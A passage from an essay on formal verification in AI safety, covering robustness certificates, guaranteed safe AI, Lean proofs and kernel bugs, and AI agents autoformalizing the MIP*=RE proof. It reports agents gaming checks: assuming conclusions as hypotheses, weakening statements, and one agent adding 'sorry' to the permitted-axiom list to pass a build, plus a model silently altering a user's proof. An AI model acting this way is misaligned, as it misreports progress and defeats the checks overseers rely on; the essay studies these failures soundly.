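Voráček and Hein scaled this up to a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The method certified every image as robust within a distance of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They compared the risk to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test.

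Ordinary classifiers fared much better. In one comparison, the standard method certified 60.2% of images at a distance of 0.5, and a sound version certified 60.0%. Voráček and Hein found no false certificate for a normally trained network, though they point out that this doesn't prove there are none.

Jin and colleagues reported false certificates for a normally trained network, with an attack success rate of up to 21.11% using 100 noisy copies per image. With 10,000 copies and the same amount of noise, the rate fell to 4.79%. Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce the attack. They suspected that it had counted unlucky votes as adversarial examples, especially since it tried many candidates for each image. I think the drop in the success rate supports them, because taking more copies reduces bad luck in the vote but doesn't make the arithmetic more precise.

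To repair the guarantee for images, Voráček and Hein draw the noisy pixel values directly from a fixed grid, with probabilities calculated by exact arithmetic, so the network receives no stray digits. Rounding inside the network no longer affects the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any classifier. Certifying a CIFAR10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all images share the same noise, and 31.70 seconds if each gets its own. For the one-line classifier, the repaired method certifies a distance of only 0.6, which correctly excludes 0.

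### Guaranteed safe AI

A robustness certificate covers a small part of what can go wrong. A proof that a classifier recognises a stop sign when every pixel changes by at most 0.1 doesn't cover a sign that somebody has turned sideways. David Dalrymple and colleagues have a much broader guarantee in mind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
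- A **specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety, as people who build critical infrastructure already must. They also forecast that research on their approach could plausibly provide such guarantees while staying competitive with AI that has none.

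The specification may be wrong and the verifier may have bugs, as even proof assistants sometimes do, but critics worry most about the world model. A verifier can prove that an AI is safe in the model, but no proof can establish that the model matches the world, which has to be checked by observation. Engineers struggled with rounding even though they had an exact standard for computer arithmetic, and no such standard exists for a hospital or a power market. A capable AI may also search through so many plans that it finds one that causes harm the model leaves out.

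Proponents answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the world might do and some things it won't. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and brakes when an obstacle is one metre ahead. Ignoring any delay in braking, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ measures the grip of the floor and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. On dry concrete, with $\mu = 0.7$, it stops in 0.29 metres. On spilt oil, with $\mu = 0.05$, it needs 4.1 metres, so a proof that assumed dry concrete would not apply. A conservative model would allow any grip from 0.05 upwards. The robot could then have a valid guarantee, but only if it never went faster than 0.99 metres per second, about half its original speed.

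Proponents also suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a simpler, safe controller when observations contradict the model. This would let the robot go faster on dry floors. But the robot might detect the oil only by driving onto it at full speed, so the proof must also show that the monitor will react in time. Keeping several world models, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does, helps only if one of them is right.

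The answer is convincing for machines whose surroundings engineers can measure and bound. It is much weaker for an AI that advises a government or writes to millions of people. A conservative model would have to allow for almost any human reaction, so a verifier using it would approve very little. Proponents can fairly say that ordinary testing relies on a world model too. A company that tests its robot in one warehouse and sells it for use in others implicitly assumes that their floors are similar.

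## Gaps found and closed by machine-checked proof

Only observation can check a world model, but a computer can check every step of the deduction that starts from it. A program that does this is a proof assistant, and the best known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Here is part of the heater guarantee in Lean, with temperatures in whole degrees:

```lean
theorem stays_below_26 (old new : Nat)
    (cool : old < 25) (slow : new ≤ old + 1) : new < 26 := by
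  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. The numbers `old` and `new` are the room's temperatures before and after a minute with the heater on. The hypotheses are that the room starts the minute below 25 degrees (`cool`) and warms by at most one degree (`slow`). The conclusion, after the last colon, is that the room ends the minute below 26 degrees.

The last line is the proof. `omega` is a tactic, a small program that searches for a proof, in this case by whole-number arithmetic. If it succeeds, it produces a proof term, a complete record of the proof in Lean's basic language. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that the proof term proves the statement. The tactic doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject a bad proof term whatever produced it. This is why mathematicians can use formal proofs written by AI systems they don't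 trust.

The kernel accepts a few axioms without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, including a version of the axiom of choice, but users can add others. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

In Lean, you can write `sorry` in place of a step you can't prove yet. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, so you can work on the rest of the proof and come back later. `sorry` is implemented as an axiom that proves anything, so it also appears in the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

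You can remove a `sorry` without proving anything by assuming the conclusion. For example, you could add `(h : new < 26)` to the hypotheses above and replace `omega` with `exact h`. Lean would give no warning of a missing proof and list no extra axiom, but the theorem would only state that if the new temperature is below 26, it is below 26. Such an assumption is obvious in a three-line example but much harder to spot in a hundred thousand lines.

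### The gap under MIP\* = RE

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions provers who have unlimited power but may lie. Two provers who can't communicate are more useful than one, because the verifier can compare their answers. Fortnow (2020), in *MIP\* = RE Redux*, likens them to suspects in separate interrogation rooms. In 1990, he showed with László Babai and Carsten Lund that two such provers can convince the verifier of anything that has an exponentially long written proof.

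In January 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen announced that the limit on length disappears if the provers share entangled quantum particles. For example, the provers can then convince the verifier that a program stops, however long it takes. The theorem is called MIP\* = RE, where MIP\* is the class of problems a verifier can check this way and RE is a class that includes the halting problem.

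The proof relies on the low-degree test, which checks that the provers' answers come from a polynomial of low degree. With 10 variables that can each take 1,009 values, a polynomial has about $10^{30}$ values, far too many to read. The verifier instead asks one prover for the value at a random point and the other for the whole polynomial on a random plane through that point. It accepts if the two answers agree at the point. The key lemma is soundness, which means that provers who nearly always pass must be answering from a low-degree polynomial. Entangled provers can coordinate in new ways, so soundness against them needs its own proof.

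*Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate* (Vidick, 2013) gave a proof that adds one variable at a time. Each step introduces error, and the total would be too large, so each step ends with a procedure called Consolidation, meant to bring the error back down to a fixed level. *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) explains why this fails. When the error is too large, Consolidation finds the part of the quantum state space where the provers' measurement does badly and applies the soundness theorem again there. That application has its own Consolidation steps, which lead to further applications, and the error grows each time until the theorem no longer applies.

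The error came to light in 2020, after the announcement of MIP\* = RE. By then the faulty proof had been public for seven years and had passed peer review at a leading journal. *Two-Player Entangled Games are NP-Hard* (Natarajan and Vidick, 2018) had reused it, and three later results, including MIP\* = RE, relied on that version. The publisher retracted the 2018 paper by agreement with its authors. In an *Erratum* (2020), Vidick wrote that the error invalidated the proofs of his main hardness results, and that it was still an open question whether the soundness theorem held as originally stated.

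Ji and colleagues repaired the proof of MIP\* = RE with a weaker test, which limits the exponent of each variable separately. For example, $x^2y^2$ has total degree 4 but individual degree 2. This test uses lines parallel to an axis instead of planes.

Provers can fool the weaker test more often. Suppose there are 10 variables, each with a maximum power of 3, and the first prover answers with the values of $x_1^4$. This polynomial is constant along nine of the ten axis directions, so the second prover can answer correctly along those nine and fail along the tenth, and the provers pass 90% of the time. Yet if each variable can take 1,009 values, no permitted polynomial matches the first prover's answers on more than 0.4% of points.

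The soundness theorem for this test therefore has to allow an error that grows with the number of variables. The old proof gives this kind of bound if you leave out Consolidation, and the bound is enough for MIP\* = RE. It wasn't known to be enough for some of the other results affected by the mistake.

People found and repaired this gap without a proof assistant, but MIP\* = RE then depended on a new proof about a hundred pages long. When *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2021) presented the theorem in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the editors noted that the full paper was, unusually, still under review.

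### What the agents found in the replacement

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate the replacement proof into Lean. Ji, who had helped write the original proof, was one of the four authors. The formal proof took 63 days, and the finished library has 126,367 lines, all written by AI. Human supervisors set goals, decided what to do when the paper and the formal version disagreed, and checked the final statement.

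The project recorded each suspected disagreement in a gap note. Nine of the 25 notes turned out not to describe a discrepancy. The team resolved thirteen by repairing the formal proof and three by correcting the statement of a theorem. Several of the thirteen repairs also replaced a wrong error bound in the printed proof.

One correction raised the minimum value of a number $k$ in the main theorem. The theorem as printed requires $k$ to be at least $md$, where $m$ is the number of variables and $d$ is the highest power allowed. But a later step uses a standard inequality about random samples, which requires $k$ to be at least $2d/(1/(200m)) = 400md$. With $m = 10$ and $d = 3$, the minimum is 12,000 rather than 30. Lu and colleagues attribute the printed condition to a typographical error.

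Another gap was in a trivial case. If $d = 0$, the printed condition allows $k = 0$, which makes the theorem's error bound zero. The theorem would then imply that the provers match a constant polynomial perfectly even if they always fail the test. A prover who answers 0 at one point and 1 at another is a counterexample, so the corrected theorem also requires $k$ to be positive.

A third was an inequality in the induction,

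$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{100m}\right)(m^2 + 3) \le (m+1)^2,$$

which the paper justified by saying that $m$ is at least 2. The induction starts at $m = 1$, where the left side is 4.04 and the right side is 4. The agents got past this by proving a tighter bound on one of the errors.

None of these corrections threatened MIP\* = RE. With the two new conditions on $k$, the main theorem holds with its printed error bound, which is

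$$100{,}000\,k^2m^4\left(\varepsilon^{1/40{,}000} + (d/q)^{1/40{,}000} + e^{-k/(2{,}560{,}000\,m^2)}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the provers' chance of failing the test, and $q$ is the number of values each variable can take. An error bound above 1 is uninformative, and this one is above 1 unless $k$ is more than about 125 million times $m^2$. The change from $md$ to $400md$ can therefore matter only if $d$ is more than about 300,000 times $m$. The bound is also uninformative for provers who fail more than once in $10^{840{,}000}$ attempts. This doesn't matter for MIP\* = RE, which is about what is possible in principle, but it makes such a bound unsuitable for certifying a machine.

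With newer models, the same team later improved the exponent from 1/40,000 to 1/8,192. The printed proof had twice used a general inequality that weakens the bound by a square root each time, although a stronger inequality was available. The team also formalised a second component of MIP\* = RE in 298.5 hours of working time. According to Lu and colleagues, Vidick has since used their library to complete a machine-checked proof of the whole theorem.

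### One sorry left

On 29 April 2026, 114 of the project's 283 target declarations (formal definitions and theorems) were not fully formalised. These counts come from the team's blueprint, a chart that links each claim in the paper to its Lean version and records what depends on what. The Lean files alone made the work look almost finished, because they contained only one `sorry`, in the main theorem.

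The missing steps had become hypotheses. If an agent couldn't construct an object that a lemma needed, it could assume that the object existed. The lemma then compiled without a `sorry`, but anyone who used it had to supply the object. A draft of the main theorem from 12 April even assumed a "bridge package" that contained the theorem's own conclusion, and all the proof did was extract it. The proof didn't use the assumption that the provers pass the test.

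Agents also weakened conclusions. One lemma had to prove that certain operators exist close to a given measurement. An early version left out the closeness requirement and let the operators act on an unrelated space, so a single trivial operator satisfied it. The proof was valid, but the next stage couldn't use the result.

The main theorem remained the only `sorry` for 335 commits (saved sets of changes), until 8 May. Meanwhile, the blueprint grew to 672 targets, 292 of them unfinished, as people and agents noticed missing lemmas. That day, the team rejected a change that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. One of the original paper's authors then compared nine of the Lean statements with the paper. From 11 May, agents had to restore the paper's exact statements even if that meant putting a `sorry` back. The number of `sorry`s rose from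 one to ten even as the project progressed, then fell to zero on 23 May.

The team added five checks during the project:

- A scanner looks for hypotheses that resemble the theorem's conclusion.
- Another looks for words like "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions" in the formal versions of the paper's claims.
- A new helper structure needs a theorem that constructs it, a theorem that uses it, or a recorded task to finish it.
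- An audit asks the kernel which axioms each important theorem depends on.
- A comparison of the blueprint with the Lean files looks for claims that someone has marked complete too early.

When the team ran the finished word scanner on old versions of the library, it flagged 63 declarations in the 6 May version and none in versions from 11 May onwards, the day the scanner came into use. This drop is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because an agent can pass a word scanner by choosing a different name. The automatic checks caught few problems after they became compulsory. Of 4,113 recorded runs, 49 failed, seven because the checks found a problem and the rest because of timeouts and similar faults. Reviewers, most of them AI agents, had usually found the problems earlier.

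Agents could also change the checks. On 20 May, an agent trying to fix a failed build added `sorry` to the audit's list of permitted axioms. Another audit detected the change after 14 minutes, and the team restored the list before the change reached the main version.

In July, the team copied the main theorem's statement and every definition it uses into a single file, and a standard Lean tool confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement. This is the most useful safeguard for an outside reader, who can read that file and rely on Lean's kernel to check the rest of the library.

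### A lemma its author doubted

In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, publicly challenged people to formalise a proof of his so that a machine could check it. He called the challenge the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem that lets mathematicians apply algebraic methods to problems in analysis, and a large new theory depended on it. Unlike Vidick in 2013, Scholze had a particular reason to ask for a machine check. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, still had slight doubts about it, and thought that nobody else had dared to check the details.

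A group led by Johan Commelin checked the lemma that worried Scholze most within about six months, and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof was right apart from small imprecisions, but Scholze said that one of them had made him sweat. The argument measures an object's size by its smallest representative, which may not exist. For example, the numbers 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on get as close to 1 as you like, but none equals 1. Picking the smallest representative is therefore invalid, so the proof has to use one that is nearly smallest and keep track of the difference.

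The repair was easy, but Scholze said this was just the kind of oversight he had been worried about. The group also found that a simpler construction could replace a difficult theorem he had cited. This is hard to notice when reading a paper, whereas a formal proof records everything it uses.

### Theorems used in AI safety

Brcic and Yampolskiy count Arrow's theorem on voting among the limits on AI. The theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings of options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that if a rule always respects unanimous preferences, and the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, then one person's strict preferences always decide the group's ranking.

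In 2007, Freek Wiedijk formalised one of John Geanakoplos's short proofs of Arrow's theorem in the proof assistant Mizar. In 2009, Tobias Nipkow published Isabelle formalisations of two of Geanakoplos's proofs. He also derived a related theorem that nearly every voting rule gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly. Nipkow reported gaps in the printed literature, but both theorems held.

The formal statement is useful even to readers who never doubted the proof, because it has to include every condition. There must be at least three options, since majority voting satisfies Arrow's requirements when there are two. There must also be finitely many voters, since Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that a rule for infinitely many voters can meet the other requirements without a dictator. Anyone who applies the theorem to an AI that combines people's values can check these conditions, along with the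 less obvious one that the AI receives only rankings. The theorem does not cover an AI that also receives information about how strongly people feel.

Geoffrey Irving's Lean formalisation of the doubly-efficient debate theorem covers the version in which human judgements are partly random. This version assumes that if the probability of each judgement shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the computation's final answer shifts by at most $K$ points. The number of judgements the protocol needs grows like $K^2$, because estimating a probability ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many samples.

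Such a proof must keep the sum of many small errors below a fixed amount, and the printed proof of the low-degree test went wrong several times in doing this. A machine check is therefore worth having, but it doesn't establish the value of $K$ for a real question. If $K$ is 1,000, the protocol needs on the order of a million judgements.

More recent formalisations rely heavily on AI. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 completed projects, of which AI systems wrote 102 and people wrote 70, with the rest mixed. AI also wrote all but one page of the paper. The archive accepts no project that contains a `sorry` or an axiom beyond the standard three. Most of the projects are pure mathematics, but one is about when a program can learn to produce new sentences in an unknown language from examples.

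The repaired theorem about natural latents, which Lean also checked, is more closely related to AI safety. To write their original argument in Lean, Wentworth and Lorell would have had to prove that the ratios between their probabilities were close to 1, and they would have found that they couldn't.

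## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

Lean would have caught Wentworth and Lorell's mistake, but verifying a proof in Lean doesn't rule out every error. Lean's kernel could have a bug and accept an invalid proof. The formal statement could differ from the claim people care about. The formal proof could also differ from the written one, in which case Lean hasn't checked the written one.

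### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

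The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean users can define data types with parameters that the definition never uses. When such a type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel made an auxiliary copy without the unused parameter and never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there led to a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

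Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported it as issue 14576. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to extracts from their postmortem that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident, because Lean's front end rejects the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's proof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people you don't trust.

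The usual defence is to run the proof through a second kernel that somebody else wrote. One such kernel, Chris Bailey's nanoda, did check the neglected parameter. However, it failed to check a type name in another kind of expression, and the disproof had an expression of that kind in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. A week-old version of nanoda therefore accepted the disproof too. Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's bug, which was fixed a week before Lean's was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it ports that part of the official code.

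A second kernel helps to the extent that it wrongly accepts different proofs from the first. But an AI system trying to get a proof accepted chooses that proof deliberately. It needs only one that gets past every checker, and it may combine unrelated bugs in the checkers to build it.

Patrick Hulin found another bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed it on 22 July. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists several more soundness fixes from August, including one for another bug that affected comparator.

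The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), also from August, describes a subtler bug, reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with the help of the company's internal models. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses an equality, which is normally harmless. But if the test had found A equal to B and B equal to C, the kernel also treated A as equal to C, even when testing A against C directly would not have found them equal. The kernel's results therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent used this to construct two proofs of `False`. nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof that used a different bug, fixed in the same release.

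Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, also reportedly helped people find seven bugs in Rocq. It's hard to know how worrying this is, because each reported bug leaves one fewer for a dishonest proof to rely on, but the models that find bugs could also exploit them.

Errors outside the kernel can matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of a fault in a function that extracts substrings. Trail of Bits stresses that this wasn't a kernel soundness bug.

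Several checkers together can still give strong evidence. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. There was no written proof to compare it with. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, every kernel accepted the proof, and one of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement was a one-line definition already in Lean's mathematical library, so Alpöge hadn't written it himself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof.

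### Statements that mean something else

Most statements need more than one line from a library. Suppose you want to prove that an AI agent never spends more than its limit, and you write:

```lean
theorem never_overspends (limit spent : Nat) :
    0 ≤ limit - spent := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this proof even though it contains no information about the agent. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, so Lean defines 100 − 1,000,000 as 0, and the theorem holds even for an agent that spends ten thousand times its limit. You wanted to prove `spent ≤ limit`, which requires a hypothesis about what the agent does.

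Mistakes like this are a particular risk in autoformalisation, where an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The system may change a theorem's statement into one it can prove, as agents did in the MIP\* = RE project when they turned missing steps into hypotheses. A change that leaves the intended claim unproved is called statement drift.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, measured how often the meaning changes when AI agents translate whole textbooks. They had agents put a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations into Lean, in a project called OpenMath, and they also took the published output of two other projects, M2F and RepoProver. An AI model compared each Lean statement with the original and judged whether the Lean statement implied it. If not, the translation counted as different:

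| Project | Statements compared | Different |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 40 (42%) |
| M2F | 1,864 | 463 (25%) |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 253 (18%) |

Lean had accepted the code in all three projects. One theorem in the textbook covers matrices of every size $n$, but the agents proved it only for $n = 1$ to $n = 7$, as seven separate theorems. Elsewhere they limited the size of a matrix where the book doesn't, or defined only one of three quantities.

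The percentages are rough. Two authors regraded 20 of the model's OpenMath verdicts and agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten statements marked as different. If that ratio held throughout, the true share of OpenMath statements that differ would be about 34%, but ten cases is a small sample. A second AI model compared the textbook with a translation of the Lean back into English and got similar rates. However, the two models gave the same verdict on only 73% of the OpenMath statements, and at those rates they would agree on about 52% by chance. For M2F, the "original" text was nearly always the project's own summary of the theorem, so the 25% mostly measures whether M2F's Lean matches M2F's own summary.

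Even with these corrections, compilation overstates how much of a book the agents have translated. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a harsher example. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through the formalised statements and said he couldn't find one without a fatal error.

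### The force in the Navier–Stokes theorem

A formal statement can also match the author's claim exactly and still leave people arguing about whether it was the right claim. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

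Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is an external force, such as stirring. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, for instance because its velocity grows without limit in a finite time.

Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem gives four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Two say that the flow always stays smooth when there is no force. The other two say that the flow sometimes breaks down, and they let the prover choose a smooth force. OpenAI's theorem is about a breakdown with a force.

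Critics object that the interesting question is whether a fluid can break down when nobody is pushing it, and OpenAI's theorem doesn't answer that. They are right about the logic. A breakdown without a force would also prove the version with one, since you could choose $f = 0$, but the reverse doesn't follow. (OpenAI's companion result on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, has no force.)

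The force also gives the prover a lot of freedom. You can write down almost any flow and use the equation to work out which force would produce it. The problem is still not trivial, because the force has to stay smooth while the flow breaks down. I think OpenAI has the better case on the official wording, provided its force meets Fefferman's conditions. But a Lean proof can't establish which question mathematicians should have asked, and Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that they were still debating it.

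### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

OpenAI published a 166-page written proof along with the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the code gives no assurance about those pages, and they start with a much smaller example. Let

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1.$$

The theorem is that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, was given a proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at $x = 0$, whereas $p(0) = 1$. The model used the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem has a verified proof, but the proof that the user supplied is still wrong.

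This is what you would expect if an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the final version proves the theorem, and nothing in the procedure rewards the system for keeping the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 concerns a function $F$ of two variables that repeats in both directions, like wallpaper, and an operation $N$ that takes its slope in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how rough a function can become when you undo $N$. If $\|F\|_r$ is the largest value reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, the written and formal versions are

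$$\|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4} \quad\text{(paper)}, \qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5} \quad\text{(Lean)}.$$

Splitting $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$, shows where the numbers come from. Undoing $N$ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about $1 + |k|$, which takes one derivative of $F$ to offset. The sizes of all the waves must then have a finite sum. The written proof uses three more derivatives to make them shrink like $1/(1+|k|)^3$, which is just enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes them shrink like $1/(1+|k|)^4$, so it needs five derivatives in all.

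The paper therefore claims a stronger lemma than the one Lean checked. The stronger lemma looks right to me, because the sum with the third power is finite. The theorem doesn't depend on the stronger lemma, since the Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with the weaker version.

A second, more substantial mismatch is in a bound involving the pressure. To show that a flow must break down, OpenAI has to rule out a different, smoother flow with the same starting velocity and force, and the bound is one step towards this. The written bound depends on a single measure of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. Neither bound obviously implies the other. The written proof also cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, which the Lean proof avoids by working in a setting where the fact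 it needs is easier to prove.

Bastounis and colleagues say they aren't claiming the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They object that people may trust the paper's lemmas because of a check that didn't cover them. That seems fair. The problem matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

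Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the written proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it. By then, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and publish new results. Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, joined the group, which has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new results.

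As of December 2026, the formal proof has held up. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that it had passed checkers that members of the community built themselves. The prize is a long way off because the Clay institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

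Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could reliably fix all these problems. They claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem. This is an impossibility claim about AI, and it too depends on a key lemma.

They begin with a list of all polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ that have whole-number coefficients and use the variables $n$ and $x_1$ to $x_9$. Imagine a textbook that picks one of them, $p_e$, and defines $n_e$ as the smallest whole number $n$ for which

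$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_9) = 0$$

has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. The book then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. This is obvious if $n_e$ exists. If every $n$ gives an equation with a solution, $n_e$ doesn't exist, and the remark is about nothing.

The theorem is that no program can determine, for every $e$, whether $n_e$ exists. Its proof relies on the result that for any program, you can write a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given $n$ exactly when the program stops on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists if the corresponding program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that solved the halting problem wouldn't be enough to determine this. You could use it to check one input after another, but if the program stops on all of them, you would never finish checking. Longer definitions of the same type produce ever harder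 problems, which is where the phrase "any computational problem" comes from.

The mathematics looks sound. The interpretive step is the claim that a faithful translator has to know whether $n_e$ exists. Bastounis and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a trustworthy translator, which must answer "this statement cannot be translated" whenever $n_e$ doesn't exist.

But translators don't normally need to know whether the things they translate are real. "The smallest even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes has more than 30 digits" is easy to put into Portuguese, although nobody knows whether there is such a number. You can also put the textbook's remark into Lean without knowing whether $n_e$ exists, by writing that there is a smallest $n$ with the required property and that $r = 1/(n+1)$ satisfies the equation. A simple program could do this for every $e$.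 If $n_e$ doesn't exist, the Lean statement is false and nobody can prove it, as it should be. The theorem is about the difficulty of proving the remark, not of translating it.

They could reply that a remark about a non-existent number is meaningless rather than false, so a false statement isn't a faithful translation of it. Philosophers have disagreed about such remarks since at least 1950, when Peter Strawson attacked Bertrand Russell's view that they are false. The headline claim holds only if Strawson is right. Even then, it would be a worst-case result about a list of all possible polynomials, and it would apply to human translators too.

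The example does illustrate a practical danger in translating a proof into Lean. The simpler equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so there is no smallest $n$ without one. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes $n_e$ equal to 0 and $r_e$ equal to 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 4. The translator can avoid this by requiring a proof that the set isn't empty.

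### Checking a safety theorem

A kernel bug is little worry for Irving's Lean proof of the debate theorem. Irving was checking his own theorem and had no reason to cheat, and anyone who doubts the result can run the proof through several up-to-date checkers. Kernel bugs would be a greater worry, and the Collatz disproof an uncomfortable precedent, if an AI system had to supply a proof of its own safety before a company would deploy it.

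The statement needs more attention. Meek and colleagues suspect that OpenMath had the highest rate of changed meanings because Lean's library contains little numerical analysis, so the agents had to build the theory themselves. A safety theorem has the same problem, since its author usually has to define an agent, a human judgement or an off switch from scratch. For the debate theorem, a reader has to check that the formal judge's answers are random in the right way, and that the limit $K$ on the effect of small errors means the same thing as in the paper.

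Even when a formal proof matches the paper exactly, some of what it proves may be trivial. If someone translated Nayebi's theorem about corrigible assistants into Lean with every definition intact, Lean would accept the part about keeping the off switch available, although that part is true by definition and guarantees nothing.

One way to catch this is to try to prove in Lean that a system you know is unsafe violates the safety condition. For the spending limit, you would try to prove that an agent with a limit of 100 that has spent 1,000,000 fails the test `0 ≤ limit - spent`. You wouldn't be able to, which would lead you to the error in the statement. For Nayebi's theorem, you would run the same check on an assistant that has cut the wire to its off switch.

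Whether the formal proof follows the written one matters most to people who want to build on the paper. A researcher designing a new debate protocol may borrow a lemma from the paper rather than from the Lean code. If the Lean version had proved only that the number of human judgements grows like $K^3$, rather than $K^2$ as in the paper, then for $K = 1{,}000$ the researcher might plan for a thousandth of the judgements in the verified bound.

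## What referees of mathematics and machine learning check

Few proofs about AI have a Lean version, so most readers rely on someone else having read the proof, usually in peer review. A journal or conference asks researchers in the field to read the paper and advise on whether to publish it. Vidick's faulty proof of the low-degree test passed peer review, and so did the Ingenia theorem.

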